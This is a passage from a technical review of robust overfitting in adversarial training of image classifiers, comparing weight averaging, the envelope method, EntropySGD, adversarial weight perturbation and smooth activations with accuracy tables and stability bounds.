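| SGD with extra data | 58.41% | 59.45% |
| Envelope method with extra data | 59.14% | 62.76% |

The envelope method gains 0.7 to 0.9 points with the adversarial loss and 3.3 points with TRADES. The SGD figures come from an earlier paper by Gowal and colleagues, so small differences in training could explain part of these gains, especially the smaller one.

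These gains probably come from a higher peak accuracy. In the comparison described earlier, a similar network, WRN-34-10, reached 51.8% at its selected checkpoint and 46.8% at the end of training. The SGD figures of 50.8% and 51.9% are close to the checkpoint accuracy, so they look like the accuracies of early-stopped networks. The results with extra data also suggest a higher peak. Wang and colleagues eliminated the late decline by training on enough generated images. If the envelope method only prevented that decline, it should have helped much less when there were plenty of images, but the gain with TRADES is 3.3 points both with and without the extra data.

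Smoothing helped TRADES about four times as much as it helped PGD training, which is hard to reconcile with the smoothness explanation. Dong, Xu and colleagues found that the gradient of the PGD training loss jumps more abruptly than that of the TRADES loss, and that PGD training overfits more, so smoothing should have helped PGD training more.

### Averaging without the penalty

Setting p to zero removes the penalty and leaves plain weight averaging, in which SGD trains as usual and the average of its weights is the final model. Xiao and colleagues compared this with eleven positive values of p, from 0.00001 to 100,000, all with TRADES. They do not say which value they used for their main results.

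The penalty made almost no difference. Weight averaging alone reached 63.17%, and the eleven runs with a penalty averaged 63.10%, ranging from 62.40% to 63.86%. The best result came at p = 1, but p = 0.1 and p = 10 both did worse than no penalty.

With a step size of 0.1, plain gradient descent on the penalty alone diverges once p exceeds 20, so the runs with p = 100,000 must have used much smaller steps or applied the penalty in some other way.

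The amount of averaging, in contrast, made a large difference:

| Weight τ on the old average | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 56.86% | 57.78% | 58.34% | 60.32% | 62.57% | 63.17% |

At τ = 0, the method is the classical proximal point method, which jumps all the way to each new solution. Xiao and colleagues prove that it is uniformly stable for convex losses, even when they are not smooth. Yet it performs about as well as SGD and does not prevent robust overfitting, while weight averaging works despite having no such guarantee. The ranking implied by the convex theory is therefore the reverse of what happens in practice. This does not refute the theorem, because networks are not convex and the inner solutions are inexact, but it suggests that the theorem does not explain why the method works.

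For a convex loss with L = 1, τ = 0.995 and 200 averaging steps, the bound is 0.00004/p, where p is the penalty. Reducing p from 1 to 0.00001 raises the bound from 0.00004 to 4, while the measured robust accuracy at these two penalties was 63.86% and 63.38%.

### Two readings of weight averaging

Xiao and colleagues have analyzed weight averaging twice, with different conclusions. Their 2022 paper finds that averaging halves the bound on the gap. For convex losses and a constant step size, the bound on the distance between two runs grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the bound for the averaged weights is about half the bound for the final weights. If the gap followed this bound, averaging would have the same effect as training for half as long, so it would delay robust overfitting but not prevent it.

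The 2024 paper states that weight averaging is not guaranteed to be uniformly stable, and treats it as the limit of the envelope method as p goes to zero. The lack of a guarantee is compatible with a halved bound, since half of a bound that does not shrink with n still does not shrink with n. But treating weight averaging as this limit offers little reassurance about it, because keeping τ fixed while p goes to zero makes the step size α = (1 − τ)/p grow without limit, and the bound grows with it.

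A simpler explanation is that an average over a long run changes slowly. In their main experiments, Xiao and colleagues set τ to (t − 1)/t, which weights every step equally. After 200 epochs, half of the average comes from the first 100, which precede the learning-rate cut that usually starts the decline, so averaging works partly like early stopping.

The length of the average seems to matter. Wang and colleagues used a short moving average in all their runs, and without generated images, robust accuracy still fell by nine points. But a slow average cannot fully explain the benefit, because weight averaging also gives higher accuracy than early-stopped networks usually reach. Averaging may cancel some of SGD's random movement around a good solution, which would help whether or not the loss has kinks.

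In 2020, Chen and colleagues proposed another use of weight averaging, called learned smoothing. They combined it with self-training, in which a network also learns from the softened predictions of networks trained earlier. Dong, Liu and Shang nearly removed the decline with softened labels alone, so the combination's success fits the memorization account at least as well as the stability account.

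### Random and adversarial movements of the weights

EntropySGD, an older method for ordinary training, is a softer version of the envelope. The envelope at u depends only on the single best θ nearby. EntropySGD instead averages over all nearby weights, counting those with a low loss more. Its objective is

−log ∫ exp(−h_S(θ′) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖²) dθ′,

where γ plays the role of the penalty p. The gradient is γ(θ − θ̄), where θ̄ is the weighted mean of the nearby weights. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* proves that this objective is smooth for any nonnegative loss, even one with kinks. The smoothness constant is at most γ + γ²V, where V measures how widely the nearby weights spread. Unlike the theorem for the envelope, the proof does not require γ to exceed the loss's negative curvature. But it gives no bound on stability, and a real run has to estimate θ̄ from 20 or 30 SGD steps.

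Wu and colleagues introduced adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) in 2020 to produce a flat loss, meaning one that rises little when the weights change. They had observed that adversarial training can lead to sharp solutions, and they linked this to poor generalization. At each step, AWP looks for a small change in the weights that raises the adversarial loss, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

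The following comparison uses each network's best checkpoint, selected with a 20-step PGD attack on the test set. The figures are averages over three runs at a radius of 8/255.

| Dataset, network and attack | Adversarial training | With EntropySGD | With AWP | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.0% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | 51.9% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
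| SVHN, ResNet-18, PGD | 53.1% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, PGD | 27.7% | 28.7% | 31.0% | 30.9% |

Both methods raise the peak, since early stopping has already removed the late fall from every column. Choosing checkpoints on the test set makes all the figures slightly optimistic, but it should not favor any method. EntropySGD took about as long to run as SGD and less time than AWP, so extra computation does not explain its gain. It also ended with lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy than SGD.

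AWP does not remove kinks from the loss. For example, the slope of the loss |θ| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Averaging this loss over random noise or taking its Moreau envelope rounds off the kink. AWP instead takes the largest loss within some distance s of θ, which is |θ| + s and has the same jump in slope. Yet AWP does about as well as EntropySGD or slightly better in three of the four comparisons, and considerably better on CIFAR-100. Removing kinks is therefore not necessary for a higher peak.

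AWP's benefit could still be consistent with a stability account that doesn't rely on kinks. The effect of replacing one training example on the loss depends on how far the weights move and how much the loss changes per unit of distance. A flatter loss reduces the second factor, even if the weights move just as far. To test this, pairs of runs whose training sets differ in one example could be trained with and without AWP, measuring both the distance between the weights and the difference in loss within each pair. The comparison would ideally be made at equal robust training accuracy, since AWP also makes the training set harder to fit closely.

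### Smoothing the network itself

The ReLU activation puts kinks in the loss even without an attack, and it makes the constant L_z in Xiao and colleagues' bound infinite. Smooth adversarial training, a method from 2020, replaces ReLU with a smooth activation function. On ImageNet, this raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 33.0% to 42.3% and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points, without extra computation. A larger network, EfficientNet-L1, reached 58.6% robust and 82.2% clean accuracy.

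Stability is probably not the main reason for this nine-point gain. The maximum over perturbations still creates kinks in the loss when the activation is smooth, as it does in linear regression. The method uses smooth activations to help the training attack find harder examples and to give better gradients for the weight updates. Both effects would improve robustness from the start of training, whether or not it declines later. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, networks with a smoothed ReLU derivative still had gaps of about 40 points when trained without noise or augmentation.

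Making a network smoother in its inputs can even make the adversarial loss less smooth in its weights. Suppose that the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the allowed set, at a peak of the loss where the curvature is at least c in every direction. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* shows that a small change in the weights then moves this perturbation by at most L_z/c times as much, and that the adversarial loss is locally smooth with constant

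β + L_z²/c.

With β = L_z = 1, the constant is 2 for c = 1 and 11 for c = 0.1. It grows because a small change in the weights can move the worst perturbation much farther on a flatter peak. Many defenses flatten the loss around each image so that an attacker has less to gain. By this formula, these defenses may make training less stable in the sense of Hardt's theorem while making the network more robust.
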